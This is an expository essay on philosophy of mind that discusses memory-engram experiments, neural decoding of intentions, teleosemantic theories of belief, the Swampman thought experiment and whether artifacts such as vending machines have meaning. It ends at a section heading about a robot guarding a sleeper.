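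The 2026 review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* points out that most of what neuroscientists know about these traces comes from studies of fear. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) is an exception. Mice tend to explore a stranger more than a cagemate, and mice that had lost sleep after meeting another mouse later treated it as a stranger. If experimenters had used light to reactivate their labelled cells, the mice explored the mouse they had met and a cagemate equally two days afterwards, which suggests that they recognised the mouse they had met.

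### What does the light switch on?

It would be natural to conclude that the labelled cells are the memory. Two recent studies make this harder to believe.

Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, used a faster method that labels a cell only if it is active while a light is on. This let them separate cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, that were active at different moments as a mouse learned to fear a box. Reactivating cells active during the shocks (8 mice) or while the mice froze (14 mice) made the mice freeze in a neutral box the next day. Reactivating cells active before the first shock (12 mice) or while the mice weren't freezing (8 mice) had no such effect. Silencing the shock or freezing cells reduced fear in the original box.

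The effective cells seem to cause freezing only if they belong to a learned association. Pouget and colleagues tested whether the cells would cause freezing without one by giving mice a shock the moment they entered the box, which is too soon for them to learn to fear it. Cells labelled during those shocks did not produce freezing later.

The trace doesn't divide neatly into one group of cells for the box and another for the shock, the way a sentence describing the association has a word for each. The cells active while the mice first explored the box didn't bring back the fear, even though the mice couldn't have learned the association without that exploration. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shock may change which cells represent the box.

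Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*. They trained mice to avoid a shock zone in a circular arena and labelled cells that were active while the mice avoided it. Two weeks later, they used light to stimulate the labelled cells in a box where the mice had never learned to avoid anything. Seven mice then tended to avoid the area corresponding to their own old shock zone, while ten control mice wandered everywhere.

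The light had brought back a memory of a particular place, but recordings showed that it didn't impose a new pattern on the hippocampus. In mice running on a track, firing increased in 22 per cent of the labelled cells and 19 per cent of the unlabelled ones, and cells that fire mostly in certain locations continued to do so. Jou and colleagues think the light prompts the network to produce patterns it has already stored. A review from September 2026, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, also warns that stimulation affects cells outside the engram.

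If that is right, the labelled cells may be only a convenient place to trigger the memory, and the structure that realises it may be much larger. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) identified candidate engram cells for a single fear memory in many brain regions and tested some of them with light.

### Plans without movement

Intentions are easier to study than beliefs in one respect, because an experimenter can tell an animal what to do and then make it wait. In *Coding of Intention in the Posterior Parietal Cortex* (1997), Lawrence Snyder, Aaron Batista and Richard Andersen recorded from cells in this region, which lies between the brain's visual and motor areas. Cells there stay active while a monkey remembers a target, but this activity might only reflect attention to the target. The experimenters therefore had monkeys plan either a reach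 or an eye movement to the same remembered location. Most cells' activity before the movement depended on which of the two the monkey was planning. Attention to the location can't easily explain this difference.

In *Decoding Motor Imagery from the Posterior Parietal Cortex of a Tetraplegic Human* (2015), Tyson Aflalo and colleagues looked for similar signals in a man whose arms and legs were paralysed. They implanted electrodes in his brain, and from the activity of his cells they could work out the goal of a movement he was imagining, its path and its type.

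The paralysed man's injury had cut these signals off from the muscles that would normally have carried out the plan, but on a teleosemantic account the signals could still have the function of directing movement. The experiment doesn't demonstrate that function, because engineers added the consumer, a computer that reads the signals. The computer's success shows that the signals carry information about the plan, but we need separate evidence that the brain uses it.

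Both experiments also concern much simpler plans than the intentions Bratman had in mind. A monkey waiting to reach to the left has settled what it will do for only the next few moments, while Joan's intention to spend August at sea may have to last through months of sleep and distraction.

Erin Kunz and colleagues, in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses* (2025), used newer implants to record from four people with paralysis and decoded sentences as the participants imagined saying them. They also found a component of the activity that distinguished imagining speech from attempting it, which might help us understand how entertaining an action differs from setting out to perform it. But Joan can silently say "the moon is made of cheese" without believing it, so having a sentence in mind isn't the same as believing it. None of the experiments described here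 has isolated a belief with the content of a sentence.

### Many memories in the same cells

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that neuroscientists may never isolate such a belief because there is no separate thing to find. They begin with how we ordinarily explain actions. Suppose Joan believes that her umbrella is in the closet and also that her boots are there. Either belief could lead her to go to the closet, but one morning she might go only because of the umbrella. She could also forget where the boots are and still remember where the umbrella is. We therefore treat beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one, or act on one, without the others.

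Ramsey, Stich and Garon then describe a small artificial neural network that they trained to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network stored what it had learned in the strengths of its connections, and each connection helped produce many answers. They trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, and its connection strengths differed throughout from the first network's. Neither network had a particular part that stored the fact that dogs have fur. Nor did it seem to make sense to ask which of the stored statements had caused a given answer. They conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about.

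In mice, the extent to which memories share cells varies between brain regions. Ramirez and colleagues found that the cells activated by boxes A and C overlapped by only about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. In CA1 the overlap was about 30 per cent, and the same procedure failed to create a false memory there. That failure would be expected if it is hard to alter one memory without disturbing others that share its cells, although Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may also depend more on the timing of activity. A model that stores each memory across the whole network may therefore be a poor model of some regions.

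Even where memories do share cells, a functional part needn't be physically separate. The current in a radio aerial is the sum of the signals from every station in range, and no piece of the wire carries only one station's signal. A tuner can still select one station, and interference can block one without affecting the others. Beliefs might similarly work separately while sharing the same cells.

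This reply needs more than an analogy. When someone asks the small network about dogs, it produces a temporary pattern of activity that differs from its pattern for fish, and one might identify its beliefs with these patterns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon object that beliefs last longer. Even when Joan is asleep, she still believes that dogs have fur. The defender of beliefs therefore has to find something lasting that supports one pattern and can change without much effect on the others. Whether brains contain such things is an empirical question, and experiments that alter one memory and test several are probably the best way to investigate it.

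Another problem is that the cells involved in a memory can change over time. According to *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, the groups of hippocampal cells involved in a spatial memory overlap by only around 15 per cent over 30 days, and one set of cells can take part in many memories. Joan may believe for fifty years that Lima is the capital of Peru. If the cells involved in her belief change every month, the belief can't be identical to any particular group of them.

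However, the information may persist even as the cells change. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues, in *Long-Term Dynamics of CA1 Hippocampal Place Codes* (2013), followed thousands of cells in mice that kept returning to a familiar place. A different set of cells was active each day, but those that reappeared still fired at the same locations, and there were enough of them to preserve an accurate map. Teleosemantics can allow for this turnover more easily than a theory that identifies a belief with a fixed set of cells. If a memory system has the function of preserving information, each new group of cells can derive its function from that system. But the systems that use the information must also adjust to the change, and the theory doesn't explain how.

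### Which system uses the signal?

Ewert raises the related question of what would read the pattern if perception depended on patterns across huge numbers of cells. He prefers to think that information converges on particular cells, which pass it to the systems that produce movement.

In *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that single neurons are mostly not consumers of the signals they receive from other neurons. She thinks the receiver of a meaningful signal must be able to obtain rewards from its environment by responding to the signal, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A beaver that hears a splash has both abilities, but a single neuron has little of either, and its environment consists of other cells. Its activity may be correlated with events in the outside world, but Cao concludes that signals between single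 neurons have little or no content about those events. On her view, representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism, and any group of neurons contributes only a small part of that.

On Millikan's view, the consumer can be a part of the animal. In *Biosemantics* (1989), she allows producer and consumer to be two aspects of one system, so they needn't be anatomically separate. The systems for inference and decision that use Joan's belief about the umbrella are much larger than a neuron and smaller than Joan. Millikan's view seems better than Cao's for explaining how one part of an animal can misinform another. But neuroscientists still have to find those systems, and systems for inference may be spread as widely as the memories they use.

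When the mice with false memories returned to box A, Ramirez and colleagues found increased activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, just as they did when mice recalled a real shock. The amygdala is therefore a plausible consumer of the memory. Researchers could strengthen this case by blocking the path from the labelled cells to the amygdala and checking whether the mice still froze in box A and still avoided the labelled chamber. If the mice stopped freezing but still avoided the chamber, the memory would have at least one other consumer.

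## What must a state do to count as a belief and not merely a signal?

When someone's blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. The hypothalamus is a producer, the kidneys are a consumer, and natural selection has fitted each to the other. If that is enough for a beaver's splash to mean danger, it seems to be enough for vasopressin to mean that the blood is too concentrated. *Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga, 2016) discusses this example, which comes from Peter Schulte, and Kim Sterelny's suggestion that saliva would have to represent food. Many people would hesitate to call either a representation, and nobody would call them beliefs.

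### Does a bacterium represent anything?

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) contains the best-known version of this complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge thinks a theory should attribute representations to a creature only where doing so has real explanatory value. He objects that theories based on function attribute them to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. In the earlier example, magnets inside a bacterium lead it down to water with little oxygen. A biochemist can explain how the magnets turn it, and a biologist can explain why turning that way helped its ancestors. If it swims to its death because someone is holding a bar magnet nearby, the same two explanations cover the accident. Adding that the magnets misrepresented where the sediment is seems to explain nothing more.

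Burge thinks vision is different. A dinner plate on the far side of a table casts an ellipse on the retina but looks round. An upright oval could cast the same ellipse, so psychologists have to explain how the visual system settles on one possibility, and why it sometimes settles on the wrong one. They can't do this without mentioning what the system represents as being there. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent something as the same despite large changes in stimulation. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

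Burge also argues that biological functions cannot explain accuracy. In an interview (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". For example, an inaccurate predator detector could still be biologically useful if its frequent false alarms made the animal run more and so become stronger and more agile.

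This argument seems weaker than the one about bacteria. The animal would benefit just as much from the exercise whatever set off the alarm, so that benefit can't explain why the alarm is connected with predators in particular. Teleosemanticists can say that the detector has two functions, as Papineau said of flattering beliefs, and that only one fixes its content.

Artiga accepts that very simple organisms have representations, and he includes the Venus flytrap, which closes on an insect when something touches the hairs inside its leaves. He thinks Burge's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If being a representation is the same thing as having a certain place between a producer and a consumer, then anyone who explains the flytrap's behaviour by the functions of the producer and consumer has already explained it by a representation. Similarly, explaining that a pipe burst because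 the H2O in it froze does not show that there was no water in the pipe.

Artiga also thinks that talk of representation can be useful in simple cases. Argentine ants carry their dead out of the nest, but they are responding to chemicals. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Other social insects may recognise their dead by different chemicals or by touch. Saying that all these insects represent dead nestmates captures what they have in common, which a list of chemicals would leave out.

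Schulte replied in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019) that Artiga had answered the wrong argument and had not met the real explanatory challenge. Artiga does seem to show that a functional explanation doesn't rule out representations, but it is less clear that he has shown what representations add. We could also describe what the insects have in common without mentioning representation, by saying that their behaviour is for removing corpses.

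Other teleosemanticists tighten the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, tries to meet Burge's objection by requiring the producers of sensory representations to have constancy mechanisms. The piping plover, a shorebird, would qualify. It performs a display to lure predators away from its nest, and a predator can look very different depending on its distance and line of approach. "It saw a predator" explains the display each time, whereas no single pattern of light does. The ants, by contrast, respond to much the same chemicals every time.

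Artiga objects that this would exclude some human representations. Experiments with five-month-old infants suggest that people may have an innate representation of spiders, triggered by a fixed set of cues such as small size and curved legs. But an infant presumably needs shape constancy to see that the legs are curved, so Schulte may be able to include this case.

Smell is a harder case for Burge. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that his arguments centre too much on vision, and a creature might detect a smell in only one way but use the information cleverly. A honeybee that smells a familiar flower in the hive may fly to where it has found such flowers before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Patrick Butlin thinks a sensory state can be a representation without any constancy mechanism if it has an "active consumer", in which one process generates the behaviour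 and a distinct process fits it to the circumstances. The bee can make the same flight without the smell, so the smell helps to determine when it flies, not how. Vasopressin has no such separate role, because releasing it is how the body gets the kidneys to retain more water.

*Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* draws the line elsewhere, reserving perception for sensing that presents a thing as distinct from oneself, a kind of sensing plants have no use for. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, doubts that Burge has established his distinction between perceiving and merely sensing.

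We can ask what a belief is without settling this. Even if Artiga is right about the flytrap, it doesn't follow that the flytrap believes there is a fly in its leaves. The plover's visual state might also be a representation without being a belief, since a perceptual state could do nothing except set off a display.

### News and orders in one signal

Papineau reports that each of the vervet monkeys' alarm calls has its own response. If the eagle call can lead only to looking up, then it both signals that there is an eagle and directs the monkeys to look up, and they can't get the information without the instruction.

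Millikan calls signals of this kind pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in Hugh Lofting's *Doctor Dolittle* stories. She thinks they are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal with only these signals always knows what to do about what it detects, but it can't learn a fact now and find a use for it later.

A belief, such as Joan's belief about the umbrella, is flexible because it leaves open what to do. But it is useful to an animal only if the animal also has separate states that represent its goals, and some way of combining the two. Purely descriptive states, purely directive states and practical reasoning probably evolved together, since none would have been much use without the others.

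### What else does a belief have to do?

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Belief* gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and thinks no more about it. Days later, Kai is watching a video about molluscs with a daughter, remembers the fact and tells her. Most people who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun have never done anything with that belief except talk about it. So a belief must be available for many projects, including ones its owner has not thought of yet.

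A belief must also combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich contrasts beliefs with states that carry information but are closed off from most of the mind. Linguists often assume that a speaker's brain stores the grammatical rules of her language. Suppose Joan's brain stores a certain rule, and she believes that if English has that rule, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she also *believed* that English had the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky was mistaken. Although the stored rule helps her understand every sentence she hears, it doesn't lead her to that conclusion.

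Stich says something similar about early vision. Joan's visual system registers small differences between the images in her two eyes and uses them to work out how far away things are. She can use the result in any way she likes, but she can't use the differences themselves to reason about anything.

States like these also resist evidence. If two equal lines have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other, one of them looks longer. Joan can measure them and become certain that they are equal, and it will still look longer. Measuring the lines changes her belief about them but not the state of her visual system. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, including evidence from unexpected places. If Susan mentions that she never returned the umbrella, Joan should stop believing that it is in the closet.

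These conditions describe what a belief is supposed to do. People often don't revise their beliefs when they should, and a state that isn't revised can still be a belief, though a defective one. A grammatical rule that plays no part in Joan's reasoning about Chomsky isn't defective, because nothing selected it for that role.

The last condition is that beliefs are built from parts that can be rearranged. A creature without such parts might have one inner state for "there is a snake" and another for "there is a snake and it is raining", with nothing in common except what they represent. It would need a completely new state for everything it learned. Jerry Fodor argued that human thought can't work like this, because anyone who can think that Susan owes Joan money can normally also think that Joan owes Susan money. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different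 arrangement.

The ability to recombine parts of a representation doesn't show that a creature thinks in something like sentences, as Fodor concluded people do, because maps have parts that recombine too. If a map can show a river north of a mountain, it can also show the mountain north of the river. Maps are also easier to update in some ways. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas a list of sentences would need correcting line by line. But it is hard to draw "there are some lakes east of the mountain" without showing how many, and hard to put two contradictory beliefs on one map. Recombination isn't sufficient for belief either, since the honeybee's dance has separate parts for direction and distance.

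### A thermostat, a frog and a dog

Suppose an engineer's purposes can give a thermostat's parts functions. An old-fashioned thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms and a dial that someone sets to the temperature they want. The table compares the thermostat with the frog's prey signal and with what a dog knows about where its food is.

| Condition | Thermostat | Frog's prey signal | Dog |
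|---|---|---|---|
| Describes without also giving an order | In a crude way | No | Probably |
| Available for many projects | No | No | For quite a few |
| Combines with other states in inference | No | No sign of it | To some extent |
| Changes in response to evidence | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Has parts that recombine | No | Perhaps "prey" and "over there" | Probably, at least as a map does |

The thermostat's success in the first row is surprising. Its strip registers the temperature and its dial represents a goal, and either can change without the other. In this one respect, the thermostat is more like a believer than the frog is. But the strip can only switch the heating on or off, and nothing in the thermostat could detect a faulty strip. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) uses the example of automatic headlights, which are similarly limited. Their light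 sensor can raise a false alarm, and a sophisticated one can adjust the brightness of the lamps, but the car can't use the sensor's reading to conclude that it has entered a tunnel.

The frog's signal is a poor candidate for belief because it leads only to snapping. Experience can still affect what such an animal hunts. For example, a toad that has snapped up a bee and been stung may refuse bees afterwards. But this changes how the toad responds to things that look like bees, which is different from concluding that the thing in front of it stings.

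In *Short Cuts by Dogs in Natural Surroundings* (1987), Nicole Chapuis and Christian Varlet walked Alsatians on a lead to one piece of hidden food and back, then to another and back, before letting them go. After reaching one piece, the dogs usually took a short cut to the other, over ground they had not crossed on the lead. They seem to have combined what they learned on the two walks. That looks like inference, though a dog might also do it by keeping track of its own movements, without any general ability to reason.

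John Pilley reported in 2013 that his border collie, Chaser, could distinguish a command to take a ball to a Frisbee from a command to take the Frisbee to the ball. This is Fodor's kind of recombination. But Chaser was one dog with years of training, and understanding a command is not the same as believing something. We have much less reason to think a dog could believe something like "there are no snakes in any garden in this street".

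Most of these conditions have no obvious threshold. A state that serves two projects is slightly more like a belief than a state that serves one, but no particular number of projects turns it into a belief. Fred Dretske thought of believers as having an integrated collection of representational systems that they acquire partly by learning and use to guide behaviour. He regarded how rich the collection must be as a matter of terminology. That seems right about borderline cases like toads, but it doesn't make the whole distinction verbal. Similarly, biologists argue about whether to call the fins of some fossil fish limbs, because the fins contain something like a wrist, but they agree that a goldfish has fins and a horse has limbs.

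### Does belief require consciousness?

One might object that the table leaves out the most important row, which is feeling. A dog presumably feels something when it smells its dinner and a thermostat presumably never feels anything, and perhaps this is why only the dog has beliefs.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argues that a belief must at least be the kind of state that could become conscious. Requiring every belief to be conscious all the time would be too strong, since people keep their beliefs while they are asleep. Searle's argument starts from the claim that we always think of things in one way rather than another. Someone who has never studied chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, even though a glass of one is a glass of the other. Searle thinks that no facts about her behaviour or her neurons could settle which of these she wants.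 When she thinks about it consciously, however, she thinks of it as water. He concludes that an unconscious state can have a definite content only because it could produce a conscious thought. *Reflecting Nature* raises a similar worry about perception, namely how a state could amount to a subject's perspective "if not as an experience".

Functionalists answer that the difference lies in how people use their thoughts. Suppose Joan has never heard of H2O and concludes from the name that it is an industrial chemical. She will drink from the tap but refuse a bottle labelled "H2O". Her thought about water combines with her belief that water is safe, and her thought about H2O combines with her belief that industrial chemicals are not. The two thoughts therefore have different roles, whether or not she is conscious of either. In a related dispute, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that teleosemantics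 can't explain how someone represents one thing in two different ways. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't need to treat these ways of representing as a further part of content, because she has another explanation of how people can fail to realise that two of their thoughts are about the same thing.

Searle might answer that someone determined enough could always reinterpret Joan's behaviour. But consciousness doesn't obviously do more to settle what her thought is about. If the word "water" passes through her mind, perhaps with an image of a glass, we still have to say what makes the word and the image about water. The functionalist's answer is stronger because it at least begins to explain this.

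Perceptual psychology also counts against a close connection between consciousness and representation. Burge says much of perception is unconscious and too fast for introspection. He also thinks that sensations such as pains and tickles are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate, and that how they feel depends mainly on the underlying brain state. In *Perception* (2014), he treats consciousness and representation as two marks of mind. Neander and Papineau, who disagree with him about functions, likewise allow that a being could have conscious sensations without genuinely representing anything.

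Stich thought that people can usually become aware of their beliefs and report them. But a state's causal role can explain this kind of access, and a system could report on its own states without having any subjective experience.

Meeting every condition in the table would not show that a system felt anything, because the conditions concern what its states are for and what other states can do with them. Some functionalists believe that the right organisation is also sufficient for feeling, but they need a separate argument for that, and probably a different list of conditions. We also can't infer that a creature without beliefs has no feelings. The frog fails nearly every condition, but that is not evidence about whether it can be in pain.

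## Could something that did not evolve have beliefs?

On Millikan's theory, a dog's beliefs depend partly on how dogs evolved. A creature could behave just like a dog, with the same processes inside it, and have no beliefs because it lacked the right kind of history. Philosophers have mostly tested this idea on an imaginary creature with no history. Computers and robots didn't evolve either, but they have a history because people design and copy them.

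### A man from a swamp

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

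Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise anyone, because he "never cognized anything in the first place", and couldn't mean anything by "house", because he had never learned the word. Davidson didn't deny that a thing made by accident, or by engineers, could think, but he thought Swampman needed time to acquire a history of dealings with the world.

Millikan had described a similar double three years earlier, but what mattered most to her was that it had no evolutionary past. A few months among houses might satisfy Davidson. They wouldn't obviously satisfy Millikan, because nothing in Swampman's head is *for* learning. (Philosophers who think that learning can create functions directly, such as Garson, could say that Swampman starts to acquire some as soon as the synapses in his new brain begin competing.)

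Critics use the story to argue against teleosemantics as follows:

- If teleosemantics is true, nothing has beliefs without a suitable history of selection.
- Swampman has no such history.
- Swampman has beliefs.
- Therefore teleosemantics is false.

Everyone agrees that Swampman lacks the history, since that is part of the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that neither God nor a machine copied him from Davidson. Everyone also agrees that the same chemical processes occur in his brain as would have occurred in Davidson's. They disagree about whether any of his states can be true or false, for example whether anything in his head could be mistaken when he says "The bank is dry".

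### Are we wrong to think that he has beliefs?

Millikan and Neander answer that Swampman has no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of their defence is that we naturally think he does out of habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has come from a process of design, if we count natural selection as one, so when we see something intricate we assume that it is for something. On this account, we wrongly assume this about Swampman's eyes, and then about his apparent thoughts.

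Consciousness makes it harder to accept that Swampman represents nothing. Many philosophers think that what a person feels depends only on her present physical state. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red whenever Davidson would have had one. It would then presumably seem to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske replied by denying that consciousness depends only on a creature's present state. Neander and Papineau can reply that, on their view, a creature could be conscious without representing anything, although it is difficult to imagine an experience of red in which nothing seems to be red.

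Perhaps the disagreement is only about words. Millikan compares it with William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him. He has gone round the squirrel in the sense that he has been north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that he has been behind it. Usually the two go together, and when they don't, we can choose what to say. Thinking about one's wife likewise usually involves an evolutionary past, past dealings with her, a certain arrangement of neurons, and dispositions to react to her, but Swampman has the neurons without the past.

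Millikan denies that we are equally free to choose here, because the choice affects which science applies to Swampman. She separated human from Martian psychology because humans and Martians share no ancestors, and Swampman shares none with us either. We can draw inferences from humans to Swampman only through Davidson, who has the same physical structure. If humans generally salivate, Davidson probably does, so Swampman probably does too. But nothing connects Swampman directly with the rest of humanity. All possible swamp people don't form a natural kind either, because we could change one of them a molecule at a time into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower without crossing a natural boundary. Millikan concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to Swampman. She adds that thinking is no more the function of his brain than making good soup for cannibals is, if it would do that.

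This is a good argument that Swampman isn't human, but a less convincing one that he doesn't think. A doctor could use an ordinary medical textbook to treat his broken leg, and it would be strange to say that the book didn't apply to his leg.

Millikan's other argument concerns what Swampman's thoughts could be about. Suppose we say that he is thinking of Davidson's wife because he is disposed to react to her and to hardly anyone else. He would also react to her sister Elise if he mistook Elise for her in the garden. He might react to a lookalike from Australia who moved to Berkeley, and he wouldn't react to Davidson's wife if she were well disguised. To exclude these cases as abnormal, we need a standard for normal conditions. The conditions in which humans have usually lived don't provide one for Swampman, who isn't human, and he has no past of his own to provide another. Millikan concludes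 that only history can determine what a thought refers to.

Anyone who rejects her view has to say which circumstances count, which is difficult. Her argument works best for thoughts about particular people and things. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) allows that his own swamp double might be unable to think about his wife, Rose, or about Nelson's Column. But he finds it odd to deny that the double could represent the wetness of the water he is standing in. If the double climbs out and sits on the dry bank, it is hard to believe we would need to know the double's past to understand why.

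### Could he have beliefs without refuting the theory?

Papineau used to dismiss the intuition too. He changed his mind after Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student at King's College London, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat. Papineau first thought that they might be conscious, which would be reason enough not to. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows and pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person seems different because people have plans and relationships. On Papineau's theory swamp people couldn't plan anything, yet eating them would clearly be wrong.

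David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had made a similar objection in 1997. As Papineau retells it, future surgeons use silicon implants to help patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. The implants did not evolve, but they have a selectional history of a sort, because they result from a technician's beliefs and desires, which have histories of their own. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore imagine an identical implant that forms by chance in the laboratory overnight and that a surgeon uses by mistake. If it worked perfectly, it would be absurd for the patient to complain about its origin.

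Papineau now answers both objections by distinguishing the role of a belief from whatever fills that role. Morally and medically, we care that someone has states that respond to the world and guide action. Teleosemantics is a theory about which states fill this role in the actual world. A thirsty traveller in an alien desert would be delighted to find a pool of clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H2O, but her delight would be no evidence against the theory that water is H2O. Similarly, the possibility that something else could fill the role of belief is no evidence against a theory of what actually fills it.

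Papineau says that chemists can tolerate a few exceptions, such as heavy water, but that his theory would be false if there were many real swamp people. The theory therefore depends on there being no real cases of the same sort. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that the objection can be restated without an imaginary creature. A real case might be the first animal in which a mutation happens to connect a detector with useful behaviour. The detector's signal has no function yet, although the animal uses it just as its descendants will. However, it seems tolerable to deny that one new signal has content, and a single mutation is unlikely to produce a whole believer.

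Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied to Papineau in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that his defence turns teleosemantics into a form of functionalism. One reason to think so is that if Swampman could have beliefs because his states play the right role, then playing that role seems to be what makes a state a belief. A functionalist could accept this and add that natural selection happens to have produced the states that play it on Earth.

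Schulte has a related objection, which Papineau sets out at length. Two descriptions can be true of the same thing even though only one of them captures its nature. Water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but its nature is to be H2O, because its molecular structure explains the properties by which people recognise it. A belief's history doesn't seem to explain what the belief does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without that history.

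Papineau denies that the nature of a kind must be something inside each of its members. He thinks a shared sort of history makes representation a single natural kind. One might develop this by noting that frogs, dogs and people have very different nervous systems, yet all have states that lead to success when certain conditions hold outside them. We can explain this similarity by selection, but not by the neurons of any one animal. Papineau also concedes, however, that history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today.

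He now suggests that teleosemanticists can call Swampman a fake representer, just as the liquid in the alien desert would be fake water. This brings him closer to Millikan. He could still give the same answer about eating swamp people, because what makes it wrong might be the role their states play, whether or not we call those states beliefs.

### Could functions depend on the present?

Teleosemanticists can also avoid the problem by giving up the claim that functions require past selection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rough formulation of Nanay's account, a state that directly guides action represents a condition if indicating that condition would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman could therefore represent deep water from the moment he appeared, if a state that directly guides his actions would help him stay alive by indicating deep water.

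Piccinini's goal-based functions depend on a population, so he needs to say which population Swampman belongs to. Swampman's states have functions if resembling humans is enough to make him one of them, but they may not if membership requires human ancestors.

Papineau makes a strong case for theories of representation that leave out history before rejecting them. If we know the truth condition of the frog's signal, we can predict when snapping will get it an insect, as well as when it will snap. A theory without history explains this equally well, and it can give the same explanation for creatures that never evolved. On such a theory, natural selection caused us to have representations but isn't part of what makes them representations.

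Damaged creatures raise the same difficulty. Suppose an injury stops Joan's belief about the umbrella from guiding her actions, and lightning then creates a double of her. For Millikan, Joan has a malfunctioning belief and her double has no such belief. Anyone who wants to explain malfunction without history has to say why the double's idle state is supposed to guide action when it never has. Perhaps it would guide action if the missing connection were there, but so would many other bits of brain if someone connected them suitably, and we need a reason to call only the first change a repair.

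*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on an online forum, presents a choice between defining reference by past optimisation and defining it by present structure. Under the historical definition, Swampman's thoughts don't refer to anything. According to the post, this hardly matters for AI safety, because Swampman could exist only through a thermodynamic miracle. Computers don't assemble by chance, so if they have no beliefs, it must be for some other reason.

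### Borrowed meaning

A shopping list is about milk because someone wrote it and means to use it. Philosophers say that the list has derived intentionality, whereas a thing that has content in its own right has original intentionality. John Searle is the philosopher most associated with the view that computers have only derived intentionality.

Daniel Dennett rejects the view that an artifact's states mean something only to us, but his examples show why it is tempting. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If someone put its text into a computer that answered typed questions, users might feel that they were talking to a person, but it would still be a reference work. A chess computer seems more independent, because it has states about positions on the board and tries to win. But it tries to win only because people built it to, and many philosophers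 would say that its states also mean something only to us.

A state can have a "derived proper function" without having "derived intentionality", though the two terms are easy to confuse. Joan's belief about the jaffa has a derived proper function, yet it is about jaffas whether or not anyone interprets it. Similarly, a machine's states could get their functions from an engineer's intentions and still be about things without anyone interpreting them.

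### A coin tester goes to Panama

Dennett describes an American drinks machine that tests coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester enters a state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight can also put the tester into Q. We would call that a mistake, but the laws of physics alone don't make it one. Dennett says the device is a quarter detector only because the people who design, own and use it intend it to be one.

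Now suppose that the machine goes to Panama with nothing inside it changed. Mints made quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, and Dennett reports that standard vending machines couldn't tell the two apart. If the local drinks company selected the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and American quarters count as slugs. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and start using it to detect them.

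Searle, Fodor and others would accept most of this about a vending machine but deny that the same is true of people. Imagine that someone secretly moves a man called Jones to a planet where there are schmorses, animals that only experts can tell from horses. Jones sees a schmorse and thinks "horse". Does he falsely believe that he sees a horse, or has he formed his first true belief about a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is like the machine's coin tester but much more sophisticated, and that there may be no such fact.

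### A robot to guard a sleeper

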